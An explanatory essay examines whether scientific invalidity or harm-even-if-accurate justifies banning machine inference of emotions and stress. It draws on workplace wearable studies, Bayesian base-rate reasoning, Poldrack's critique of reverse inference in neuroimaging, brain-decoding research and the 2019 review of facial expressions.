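# Scientific validity as a ground for banning AI inference of mental states

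## Machine inference of mental states and two reasons to ban it

Mental-state inference is the use of a machine to attribute an emotion, intention, belief, mood or disposition to a particular person. The machine may work from a face, a voice, a pulse, a typing rhythm or a piece of writing, and its output may be a label such as "angry" or a number on a scale. Some legislators and campaigners want to ban at least part of this, arguing either that the inferences are scientifically invalid or that they would do harm even if correct. The same people often give both reasons, but the two rest on different facts and have different consequences for a ban once the technology improves.

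### A stress score for every worker

Suppose an insurance company gives its claims handlers wristbands, and each morning their manager receives a score from 0 to 100 for how stressed each handler was the day before. This scenario is plausible, since Trust for London's *Data on our minds* lists stress-measuring earbuds among current workplace devices and describes employers who use such measurements to inform management decisions.

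One handler scores 85 after a day on which she felt perfectly well. Her manager is choosing a team leader that week and picks someone with a lower score. She has lost a promotion because of a false belief about her, which a more accurate wristband would have prevented. She has little to contest it with, since the main evidence against the score is her own word.

A colleague at the next desk also scores 85, and he really was stressed, because his marriage is ending. He has told nobody at work. The manager passes him over too. He objects that the company found out something he had chosen to keep to himself and then used it. A more accurate wristband would not resolve his objection, because it would make it easier for the company to do this.

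*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) calls these routes to harm the error pathway and the success pathway. On the error pathway, an institution relies on an inference that is invalid or that does not carry over to the setting. On the success pathway, the inference is good enough to expose a secret, reveal a vulnerability or help somebody apply pressure. The labels come from Horiuchi's proposal for regulation and have no legal standing, but they fit the two handlers well. Horiuchi also points out that a bad inference does harm only when an institution relies on it.

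Some of the harm doesn't depend on whether the inference is right. *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed what 395 US adults wrote about the prospect of such systems at their own jobs. In *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2024), co-author Nazanin Andalibi reports that 51% raised concerns about privacy, 36% about wrong inferences that an employer would take at face value, and 33% about unjust decisions about their employment. One respondent expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking even when alone in my office". Much of this is expectation, which is weaker evidence than observed harm. Still, a worker who doesn't know whether the wristband works has the same reason to appear calm as one who knows that it does.

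The technology behind the case dates back to 1995, when Rosalind Picard conceived the field of affective computing. Companies later built products on it. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer, names HireVue and Cogito among the firms that developed such tools for employers, and recruitment among the most frequently cited uses. Corvite and colleagues list education among the sectors that adopted them. By 2021 the European Commission was drafting rules for emotion recognition at borders. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a major scientific review of the evidence on inferring emotions from faces, appeared in 2019. Campaigners called for bans, and since 2 February 2025 EU law has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. On the Commission's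 reading of that law, the insurance company's wristbands would be illegal.

### Accuracy and validity

The maker of the wristband will probably quote an accuracy figure, which measures how often, or how closely, a system's outputs match the right answers in a test set. Researchers call those answers the ground truth, but they are less firm than the name suggests, because somebody had to choose them. In emotion research, they are usually people's reports of their own feelings or the judgement of observers.

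The American professional standards for testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for the uses proposed. By this definition, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from the wristband's number for a particular purpose, not of the wristband itself. A number that is good enough for suggesting a tea break may be far too weak a basis for deciding a promotion.

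*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on job tests, treats validation as a chain of inferences from an observation to a decision, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane. For the claims handler, the chain would run from her pulse to a number, from one day's number to her usual numbers, from those to how she feels and copes at work, and from there to a decision not to promote her. Each step needs its own evidence, and a good result on a test set may support only one step.

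The choice of ground truth can make a large difference. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) used 6,902 Italian recordings in which speakers acted an assigned emotion and five listeners judged each clip. Individual listeners named the intended emotion 66% of the time. Neither the instruction to the speaker nor the listeners' votes record what anyone felt. Even if the listeners had agreed perfectly, they would still have been reporting how the clip sounded.

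El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured the gap between what observers perceive and what speakers feel. They took a speech model trained on observers' labels of podcast clips and used it to estimate activation, meaning how calm or excited the speaker was, in a collection of spoken monologues. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the model scored 0.48 against observers' labels and 0.029 against the speakers' own reports. A vendor could truthfully advertise the score of 0.48 to an employer who wanted to know how well the model matched speakers' own reports.

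Researchers have tested stress scores in a similar way. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin watch that computes a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, heart-rate variability (small changes in the interval between beats) and movement. Four times a day for 85 days, the students rated on their phones, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they felt stressed right then. Among the 730 students in the stress analysis, each extra point of felt stress went with about half a point on the watch. A student who went from the bottom of the scale to the top would therefore have seen the watch's score rise by around three points on average, while a typical student's score varied by more than 20 points anyway. For a substantial number of students, the score tended to fall as felt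 stress rose. The participants were students rather than employees, and the researchers had screened out people with more serious mental-health problems. A separate study, *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), also found that Garmin's score had only marginal value for predicting felt stress, and that plain heart rate did better.

The self-reports are not necessarily more reliable than the watch, since people misremember and "stress" can mean a bodily state as well as a feeling. Siepe and colleagues suggest that the watch and the survey may measure different things. If so, their disagreement would not make the watch a bad instrument, but a manager would still be wrong to read its number as a measure of how the worker feels.

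Four more terms recur in the debate, and a study of heart rate variability and stress can illustrate most of them. In *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress*, Martinez, Grover and colleagues (2022) followed 657 information workers who wore fitness trackers and reported their stress once a day for eight weeks.

- Reliability is how often the signal appears when the state is present. If half of all stressed workers show no change in heartbeat, the heartbeat is an unreliable sign of stress.
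- Specificity is how far the signal is confined to that state. Martinez and colleagues found that the features of heart-rate variability that went with stress also went with anxiety and with good and bad mood, although some link to stress remained after they had allowed for these.
- Generalisability is how far the link holds across people, cultures and situations. Laboratory studies generally find that heart-rate variability responds to stress, but among these workers it explained at most 2.2% of the variation in reported stress in the main study.
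- The base rate is how common the state is in the group before anyone looks at a signal. Only 691 of the 14,695 reports described "a lot" or "a great deal" of stress, which is under 5%. A device that raised a false alarm on one in ten of the remaining reports would produce about 1,400 false alarms, twice the number of highly stressed reports there were to find.

### The two arguments

The invalidity argument, on behalf of the handler with the wrong score, goes roughly like this:

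1. The system's output does not support the conclusion about a person's mental state that its users draw from it.
2. Institutions that act on unsupported conclusions impose losses on people without good reason.
3. Weaker remedies, such as compulsory testing or a right of appeal, would not prevent this.
4. So the law should ban the inference in the settings where institutions would act on it.

The harm-if-accurate argument, on behalf of her colleague, shares only its shape:

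1. A correct inference gives its recipient access to a mental state that the person has a claim to keep private, and the power to act on it.
2. In some relationships, employment among them, that access and power wrong or endanger the person.
3. Weaker remedies, such as consent or limits on use, would not protect someone who cannot afford to refuse.
4. So the law should ban the inference in those relationships even where it is correct.

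The third premise usually goes unstated in both arguments, though both depend heavily on it. Plenty of poor evidence is legal to use. Managers promote people on hunches, and interviewers judge character by a handshake. Anyone who wants to ban a product because it produces bad evidence has to explain why a wristband is worse than a hunch, perhaps because it reaches every worker every day, or because a number looks objective and is hard to dispute. Anyone who makes the harm-if-accurate argument has to explain why the law should forbid an employer to learn a fact about a worker, when it could instead restrict what the employer does with that fact.

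The opening premises also require different evidence. Psychologists and statisticians can investigate whether a score supports a conclusion about stress, but whether an employer should have a true reading of a worker's stress is a moral and political question that accuracy data cannot settle.

The two arguments are consistent, and Andalibi makes both in the UMSI article. If the systems work as claimed, workers still lose privacy and have to manage the feelings they display. If the systems do not work, workers are at the mercy of algorithms that their employers wrongly trust.

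### When accuracy rises

Some improvement is already visible. *Understanding Behind the Smile of Emotion Workers* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long study of a South Korean city government's call centre, where agents rated their stress after every call. The researchers used 7,442 calls by 15 agents to build models to tell high-stress calls from low-stress ones. Given one call of each kind, the best model would rank the stressful one higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The call logs, which the employer already held, contributed more than the wearable sensors. Models that learned an individual agent's patterns did better, but they needed around 300 of that agent's calls first, according to NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted*. The sample was small and from one office, and 69% is modest, but the systems have room to improve.

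Higher accuracy, however, does not necessarily make a conclusion valid. In this study, a "high-stress" call was one that the agent rated above that agent's own average, so a perfect model would identify the calls that were more stressful than usual for that person. A manager who concluded from this that the agent could not cope with the job would still be drawing an invalid conclusion. A better benchmark result therefore does not by itself refute the invalidity argument, which fails only when the evidence supports every step from the model's output to the decision.

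If the evidence did go that far, a ban that rested on invalidity alone would lose its justification for that use. A legislature that relied on invalidity should therefore be willing to say in advance what evidence of validity would be enough. Under the harm-if-accurate argument, the same evidence would strengthen the case for a ban. Horiuchi notes that greater predictive usefulness may reduce one kind of error while making an attribution more valuable for surveillance. The call-centre researchers seem to share this worry. NYU Tandon reports that they think stress predictions should go to the agent and not to managers, and that nobody should use the data to evaluate individuals.

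How long an invalidity-based ban can last also depends on which claim its defenders are making. "It does not work yet" is a claim about current systems, and the results from the students' watches support it well. New evidence could change that, and some already weakens parts of the claim. El-Tawil and colleagues, whose model failed badly on activation, found that predictions of valence (how negative or positive a person feels) reached agreement of 0.6 to 0.8 with speakers' own reports when the speakers were talking about something personally significant.

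"It cannot work" is a claim about the inference itself. Its defenders might argue, for instance, that no bodily signal belongs to one emotion in particular, or that nobody has access to a ground truth good enough to check the answer. This claim would justify a permanent ban, but it is much harder to establish, and showing that many products disappoint is not enough. Its truth may also depend on how much the machine is supposed to infer. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) says that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, but gives a qualified yes to whether they can usefully infer some small aspect of it. That small aspect is enough for the insurance company, which needs only a rough ranking of who had a bad week to pass someone over. If the ranking is right often enough to be worth buying, the second handler can still be passed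 over, even if it is proven that the wristband will never capture anyone's true emotional state.

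## How reverse inference works and when it fails

Neuroscientists have argued since at least 2006 about how far brain scans can reveal mental states. In their standard experiment, researchers put volunteers in a scanner, give them a task that should set off a particular mental process, and record which areas of the brain become more active. Reasoning from the mental process to the brain activity is called forward inference. Reverse inference means concluding from activity in an area that the process is under way.

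A mental state can predict brain activity much better than that activity predicts the mental state. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, according to *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide for researchers. But learning, surprise and attention activate it too, so amygdala activity alone does not show that a person is afraid.

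### Poldrack's analysis

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in brain-imaging papers, including his own. One study he discusses found activity in the striatum when people punished a cheat in an economic game. Because other work had linked the striatum to reward, the study concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another study found more activity in the striatum of rats during suckling than after cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

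The reasoning in such papers is that area A is active when process M occurs, area A is active now, and so process M is occurring. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. It fails as a deduction because something other than M may have activated the area, just as a sprinkler rather than rain may have wet the grass. The deduction would work only if area A were active when, and only when, process M occurred, but brain areas generally respond to many different tasks.

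Poldrack still sees some value in reverse inference, because activity in a brain area can make a mental process more probable. How much more probable depends mainly on how specific the area is to that process, which he calls selectivity. He also points out that inferences from any other observable data, including behaviour, have the same limits. His analysis therefore applies to a scowl or a racing pulse as much as to a brain scan.

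### The probability that a scowl means anger

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. If S is the mental state and E is the signal, then:

P(S|E) = P(E|S)P(S) / [P(E|S)P(S) + P(E|not S)P(not S)]

- P(S|E) is the probability that the person is in the state, given the signal. This is what a manager looking at a score wants to know.
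- P(E|S) is how often the signal appears when the state is present, which is its reliability.
- P(E|not S) is how often the signal appears when the state is absent. A highly specific signal has a low value here.
- P(S) is the base rate of the state, and P(not S) is the remainder, 1 − P(S).

The fraction divides how often the state and signal occur together by how often the signal occurs, with or without the state.

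Here is an example with invented numbers. An office worker is angry in 5% of her moments at work. She scowls in 30% of those moments and in 5% of all others, perhaps because she is concentrating. Out of 10,000 moments, she is angry in 500 and scowls in 150 of them. She is not angry in the other 9,500 but scowls in 475 of those. So she is angry during 150 of her 625 scowls, or 24%. A scowl raises the probability of anger almost fivefold, but software that labelled every scowl as anger would still be wrong about three times out of four.

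The table adds a much better detector and varies the base rate. All its figures are invented too.

| Signal | Appears in angry moments | Appears in other moments | Share of moments that are angry | Chance that the signal means anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | 30% | 5% | 5% | 24% |
| Better detector | 90% | 2% | 5% | 70% |
| Better detector, calmer worker | 90% | 2% | 1% | 31% |
| Scowl, angrier workplace | 30% | 5% | 30% | 72% |

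The better detector's reports of anger go from mostly right to mostly wrong when it is used on a worker who is seldom angry, although the detector has not changed. It would still classify 98% of the calmer worker's moments correctly, but a detector that never reported anger would score 99%. In the last row, the crude scowl is a slightly more reliable sign of anger than the better detector's reports were at first, because anger is common there.

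When a mental state is rare, the specificity of a signal matters more than its reliability. If the first worker scowled in all of her angry moments and 5% of the others, she would be angry only 51% of the times she scowled. If she scowled in just 30% of her angry moments but only 0.5% of the others, the figure would be 76%. A signal that often fails to appear can therefore be good evidence of a rare state when it does appear, provided that little else produces it.

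### Language and Broca's area

Poldrack tried the calculation on Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. Its long association with language is one of the best-known links between a brain area and a function, so activity there looks like good evidence that somebody is using language. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity within a cube 20 millimetres wide in that region.

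| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8% of the others. If someone starts with a 50% probability that language is involved, activity in the area raises it to 69%. Poldrack also expresses the result as a Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. The factor is 2.3, and by a common convention values from 1 to 3 count as weak evidence. Only 27% of the comparisons in the database concerned language. With that as the starting probability, activity in the area leaves the probability of language below 50%, since more than half of the 365 comparisons in which the area was active did not concern language.

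The strength of the inference depended on the size of the brain region Poldrack measured. A cube 4 millimetres wide gave a Bayes factor of 4.5, and one 40 millimetres wide gave 1.7. The region that researchers usually call Broca's area is closer in size to the larger cube. The strength also depended on how mental processes were categorised. "Language" covers many processes, and he thought that powerful reverse inference would require a more detailed list of them. The database also reflected what researchers had chosen to study and publish.

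He suggested that researchers look for more selective signals, for instance in networks of areas instead of single ones. They can also raise the prior probability by choosing a task likely to involve the process, or by adding independent evidence from behaviour. His example was research on moral dilemmas, in which response times supported a conclusion about emotion that the researchers had drawn from brain activity. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* still raises the reverse-inference objection against the brain-imaging evidence in that work.

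### The replies

Some researchers thought Poldrack had shown that every reverse inference is invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain-imaging study, calls that conclusion too pessimistic. Poldrack agreed on this point. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), he regretted that the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" had spread through peer reviews and said he would never use it in a review.

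Poldrack was answering Florian Hutzler, who argued in a 2014 paper that researchers should calculate the probabilities within a particular task. A brain area may respond to dozens of mental processes, but a reading task can plausibly involve only a few processes, and perhaps only one of those activates the area. Poldrack accepted the analysis but objected that researchers rarely use reverse inference this way. They usually use it when an area is unexpectedly active in an unfamiliar task, where they have no earlier results from similar tasks.

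The same distinction applies outside the laboratory. A system tested on complaint calls and used only for them has something like Hutzler's narrow task. A camera that labels the expressions of everyone who walks through a lobby has no such limits, because those people could be doing or feeling almost anything.

Calzavarini and Cevolani report in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* that Edouard Machery (2014) proposed a different repair. He would state reverse inference purely in terms of likelihoods, by asking how much more probable the signal is under one hypothesis than under another. This removes the need to choose a prior. In the invented example, a scowl is six times as probable if the worker is angry as if she is not, so it favours anger over its absence at any base rate.

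That may be enough for a scientist comparing two theories, but it is less useful to someone deciding what to do about one person. The better detector favours anger by 45 to 1, which is strong evidence on the scale Poldrack used, yet more than two-thirds of its reports about the calmer worker were wrong. An employer who acts on each report needs to know the probability that this worker is angry, and nobody can calculate that without a base rate.

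Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish weak from strong reverse inference. In the weak form, brain activity suggests a hypothesis worth testing, while in the strong form it gives a reason to accept the hypothesis as the best available explanation. Much of the criticism concerns the strong form, and a poor signal can still be useful in the weak one. For example, a manager who sees that a claims handler has a stress score of 85 uses the score weakly if he asks her how her day went, and strongly if he gives the promotion to somebody else because of it.

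### From databases to personal decoders

Poldrack had searched BrainMap by hand. NeuroSynth, which he and others launched in 2011, automated the work and now covers more than 14,000 studies. Its software extracts the terms a paper uses often, such as "pain" or "working memory", and the brain locations the paper reports. It then estimates how strongly each location predicts each term.

In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used a database created by Tal Yarkoni to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a much-studied brain area, is selective for pain. Yarkoni rejected their conclusion in *Still not selective* and other blog posts. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, he objected that the pair had mainly compared pain with only three other groups of terms. He also objected that they had ranked the terms by a statistic that measures how certain it is that a link exists,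 when they needed to know how strong the link was.

Base rates were also a problem. NeuroSynth by default gives every term a prior of 50%, although pain appears in about 3.5% of the imaging studies and memory in 16%. Using the real frequencies would not have solved the problem, because they reflect what neuroscientists choose to study, not how often people are in pain. A bigger database can improve the estimate of specificity, but it does not show how often people experience a mental state in everyday life.

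Researchers meanwhile moved from single areas to patterns of signals across many points in the brain. A decoder is a program that learns which patterns go with which mental content. Areas that are individually unspecific may be informative in combination. However, *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* warns that a decoder used within one study may only recognise the task rather than the mental content, and recommends decoding across many studies.

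Reverse inference can work well when a decoder is trained on one person at a time. Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner who lost his voice to the nerve disease ALS, has electrodes in his brain that record the signals produced when he tries to speak. A decoder infers his intended words from these signals well enough for him to talk to his family and colleagues. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that he communicated more than 1.9 million words this way over nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute.

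Harrell is trying to be understood. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested how well decoders could identify words that people only imagined saying. Three of the participants, who all had paralysis and electrodes in the motor cortex (which controls movement), silently spoke sentences that the researchers had given them. The team trained each decoder on up to an hour of this inner speech and on older recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoders got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. With 125,000 words and two participants, they got between 26% and 54% wrong.

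The team then looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. One participant memorised sequences of three arrows and reproduced them with a joystick. While she held a sequence in mind, the team could decode its arrows with above-chance accuracy, presumably because she was repeating something like "up right up" to herself. Accuracy was no better than chance when she had to remember only one arrow, or a drawn shape that was hard to put into words. Two other participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. But when the researchers asked people to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder's output was mostly gibberish.

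An ordinary employer cannot realistically use electrodes inside the skull, and results are weaker without them. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to work out what volunteers were typing. Their system got 29% of characters wrong on average, with 18% for the best participant and 47% for the worst. With electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp and is far more portable, the average error was 65%. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, the volunteers were skilled touch typists who memorised short sentences and typed them on a special keyboard while keeping their eyes on a small square. The system analysed half a second of brain activity around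 each keystroke, so it depended on the volunteers actually typing.

Inner speech is even harder to read from outside. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) found that decoding it from EEG and MEG mostly did no better than chance, even with several methods. The cause may be a limit of the signal or a shortage of data. The second possibility motivated *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026). It cites earlier work with 175 hours of data from a person reading aloud, in which a decoder chose the right segment out of 512 nearly half the time and was still improving as the data grew.

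### When the prior does the work

Fluent output can make a decoder look better than it is. Many systems combine the brain signal with a language model, which assigns higher probability to typical sentences. In the formula, the language model supplies a strong prior, which can produce a plausible sentence from almost no evidence. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) says that researchers dispute the results of decoding unrestricted text from EEG partly for this reason and partly because a system may have memorised its material.

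*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct what people were imagining from their brain activity. Here, too, an image generator can turn a nearly useless signal into a photorealistic picture. Researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data, by generating many images and selecting the best. Across five decoders, scores were between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points lower when people imagined an image than when they saw it.

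Checking the answer is also hard, because nobody else can see what a person imagines. In the review, researchers scored reconstructions against an image only when the person was recalling a picture they had seen before. There was no ground truth for pictures that someone had made up from a concept, so the decoders may have been getting them right, but researchers could not show it.

A vendor of emotion recognition software could make both errors without noticing. Software that is told a caller is phoning about a cancelled flight could report "frustrated" nearly every time and often be right, while using almost no information from the caller's voice. To find out how much the voice contributes, a tester would have to compare the software with a version that received only the context.

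### Cooperation

Nearly all these successes required the cooperation of the person whose brain was being decoded. Participants sat through hours of recording and, most importantly, produced known words at known times, which gave the decoder correct answers to learn from. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) note in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that this is easiest when researchers present the language themselves, because they then know its content and timing.

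People who cooperate with a decoder for one purpose can still expose other mental activity to it. In the experiments by Kunz and colleagues, decoders trained only on attempted speech also performed above chance on inner speech. The team found two remedies. They could train a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, or have it start only after the user thought a keyword, which it recognised with 98.75% accuracy in one participant.

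Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, think that how well a brain signal shows an intention to communicate depends on its source. Signals in the motor cortex mostly accompany a deliberate attempt to speak. Signals that carry meaning occur when people watch a film, listen to somebody or think privately, so they are poor evidence of that intention. Sankaran and Chiong still reject a blanket ban on decoding meaning, partly because some patients have damage to the motor cortex and may have no other way to regain speech. They also reject a blanket preference for motor decoding, because there is evidence that it can pick up inner speech.

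### What follows for a ban

The logical objection that opened this debate is too weak to support a ban. Inferring anger from a scowl affirms the consequent, because a scowl does not entail anger. But doctors reason the same way when they treat a fever and white spots on the tonsils as evidence of strep throat, and they are right to do so. If affirming the consequent were enough to condemn a practice, it would also condemn medical diagnosis. Campaigners are correct that a face cannot prove an emotion, but a vendor can accept this and reply that its product only estimates a probability.

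To use the formula to calculate how likely the state is when the signal appears, the vendor needs to know how often the signal appears with the state, how often it appears without it, and how common the state is among the people the customer will monitor. The vendor can't get any of these from a single accuracy figure. Even with all three, somebody has to decide whether a 70% probability is high enough, which will depend on whether a false report leads to a friendly question or a disciplinary hearing.

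Defenders of a ban on a whole class of inference would therefore have to show that, in the settings the ban covers, no available combination of signals is specific enough to support the decisions people would base on it. Evidence about scowls can help show this for systems that rely on scowls, but it is much less relevant to a system that combines voice, typing and months of one worker's records. The claim that no such system could ever succeed is harder to defend now that decoders can recover imagined sentences, though with many errors, from signals earlier researchers could barely interpret.

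Treating the brain decoders as evidence that emotion recognition works would be equally wrong, because researchers know the right answer when a participant silently reads a sentence from a screen. For anger or stress, they have only the person's own report or an observer's opinion, and these can disagree badly. Without an agreed way to tell when the state is present, nobody can estimate two of the three numbers, and the third is a guess. This is a good reason to forbid employers to rely on a product until its maker has produced the evidence, but a weaker reason to ban the product permanently, because people may find better measures.

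The need for cooperation protects people less at work than in a laboratory. The South Korean call-centre agents rated their stress for a study, but an employer could make the same ratings part of the job. Some workers would answer dishonestly, which would spoil the model, but others would worry about being caught.

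## What facial movements show about emotion

Many emotion recognition products look for a small set of facial expressions. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* traces many of them to the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who theorised half a century ago that a handful of expressions correspond to basic emotions and that people everywhere understand them. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

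The 2019 review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* is the best-known challenge to this idea, and EU lawmakers borrowed its criteria to explain their ban. People often cite it for the claim that faces carry no information about emotion, but the review does not conclude that, and the difference affects what kind of ban its evidence can support.

### Five scientists and four criteria

The Association for Psychological Science commissioned the review from five scientists in different theoretical camps. One of them, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, told the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, that they began with very different expectations and were not sure they could agree. They expected the work to take a few months, but it took two years and covered more than 1,000 papers. Their agreement is more persuasive because two of the five, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, criticised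 their own earlier experiments for treating a posed scowl as the expression of anger. But none of the five was a leading defender of basic emotion theory. Some of its leading defenders wrote a separate article for the same issue of the journal.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) tested what they call the common view, that each of the six emotions has its own facial configuration, which people produce reliably and specifically enough for others to identify the emotion from it. They chose these six because researchers have studied them most. A search for papers on facial expressions of the six found more than 700, while a search covering love, shame, contempt and several other emotions found fewer than 70.

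"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" (Barrett et al., 2019) uses four criteria: reliability, specificity, generalisability and validity. Validity means independent evidence that the person really is in the emotional state. Researchers had almost never tested this, so the paper judges the evidence on the other three criteria. Following an earlier paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, it calls reliability strong from 70%, moderate from 40% and weak from 20%, and treats anything lower as no support. These thresholds are conventions among emotion researchers and were not derived from the harm a wrong decision could do to a person, so even "strong" evidence might be too weak for a disciplinary hearing.

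### What faces do during an emotion

In a typical experiment, researchers show volunteers something meant to provoke an emotion, film their faces and ask them what they felt. Trained coders then list the visible movements using the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), in which lowering the brows, for example, is action unit 4. FACS describes only the movements, and any emotional interpretation comes afterwards.

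The review's main figures come from a 2018 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 76 studies covering 4,487 people. On average, people made the predicted facial expression in 22% of emotional episodes, and the rate for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged .31 and ranged from .06 to .45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a smaller version of the analysis from 2017, people made every predicted expression except the one for fear more often than chance would explain.

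Barrett says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. An article on Pocket puts the figure at about 35%, including partial scowls. By either figure, angry people usually don't scowl.

Much less is known about specificity, because most researchers did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion. Some findings are discouraging. The Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is supposed to be the sign of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 produced one in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Lowered brows are not exclusive to anger either. In the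 recordings behind *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, they took up more time in expressions of sadness, disgust and fear than in expressions of anger.

People agree more about what emotional faces should look like. In two studies, researchers asked students from seven countries, including Gabon, India and Japan, to pose the expression they thought they made for each emotion. The poses matched the predicted expressions with moderate to strong reliability for anger, fear and surprise, weak to moderate reliability for happiness, and weak reliability for disgust and sadness. By contrast, volunteers in situations meant to frighten them had made the predicted fear face no more often than chance. The students may have been reproducing a shared stereotype, which software trained on posed faces would also learn.

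Barrett and colleagues rated each kind of evidence separately. These are some of their ratings:

| Evidence | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in developed countries, spontaneous expressions | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults in developed countries, posed expressions | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in small, remote societies, spontaneous expressions | Unknown | Unknown |
| Babies and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
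| People blind from birth | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |
| Observers in developed countries, choosing from a list | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Observers in developed countries, using their own words | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Observers in remote societies, using their own words (since 2008) | Unsupported | Unsupported |

### What observers see in a face

The last three rows concern a different kind of experiment, in which observers look at photographs of faces and name the emotion. The case for universal expressions rests largely on these experiments. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) cites a major meta-analysis in which 95% of the studies had observers pick from a small set of options. Western observers gave the expected answer about 85% of the time, and observers from cultures less similar to the United States did so about 72% of the time.

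The short list of emotions raises these figures. An observer who sees a scowl and must choose from six emotions cannot answer "confusion" or "gastric discomfort". When researchers made other answers available, people described scowling faces as determined or puzzled, and gasping faces as pained. Happiness is also easier to identify because it is often the only pleasant option, so an observer only has to tell pleasant from unpleasant.

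People agree less about which emotion a face shows when they use their own words instead of choosing from a list, and agreement drops furthest in societies with little exposure to Western culture. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. In their own words, the Hadza called scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they also often called frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces angry, so the 65% figure is weak evidence that they link scowling specifically to anger. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently took the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the universal sign of fear, to mean that the person was about to attack.

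### What the review concludes

Barrett and colleagues conclude that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than expected by chance. They also conclude that these links are too unreliable, with too little evidence that each expression is specific to one emotion, for anyone to diagnose an emotion from the face. They write that it is "not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile".

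"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" (Barrett et al., 2019) argues that faces convey a great deal, including social motives, but that the meaning of facial movements varies with the person, the situation and the culture. It objects to reading emotions from facial movements alone, which it calls "at best incomplete" and at worst entirely invalid, however sophisticated the algorithm. It does not claim that machines can never infer emotion, and it suggests that a system combining many kinds of measurement might do better.

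Part of the review's case is that evidence is missing. "Unknown" in the table means that researchers had not measured specificity, not that they had found it to be low. The review therefore strongly supports the claim that vendors have not shown their products to work, but it gives much less support to the claim that such products cannot work.

The ACLU went further in its article, comparing emotion recognition to the lie detector and denying that bodily movements can be reliably correlated with mental states at all. It then argued that what is true of facial muscles should also be true of gait and body language. But the five scientists did find weak correlations, and their review was about faces, so evidence about gait would have to come from other studies.

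### Later tests

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a new version of the meta-analysis, concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions. The average effect size for co-occurrence was .13, out of a maximum of 1, when only complete expressions coded with FACS were counted, and .23 when partial expressions and other coding systems were included. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was .30.

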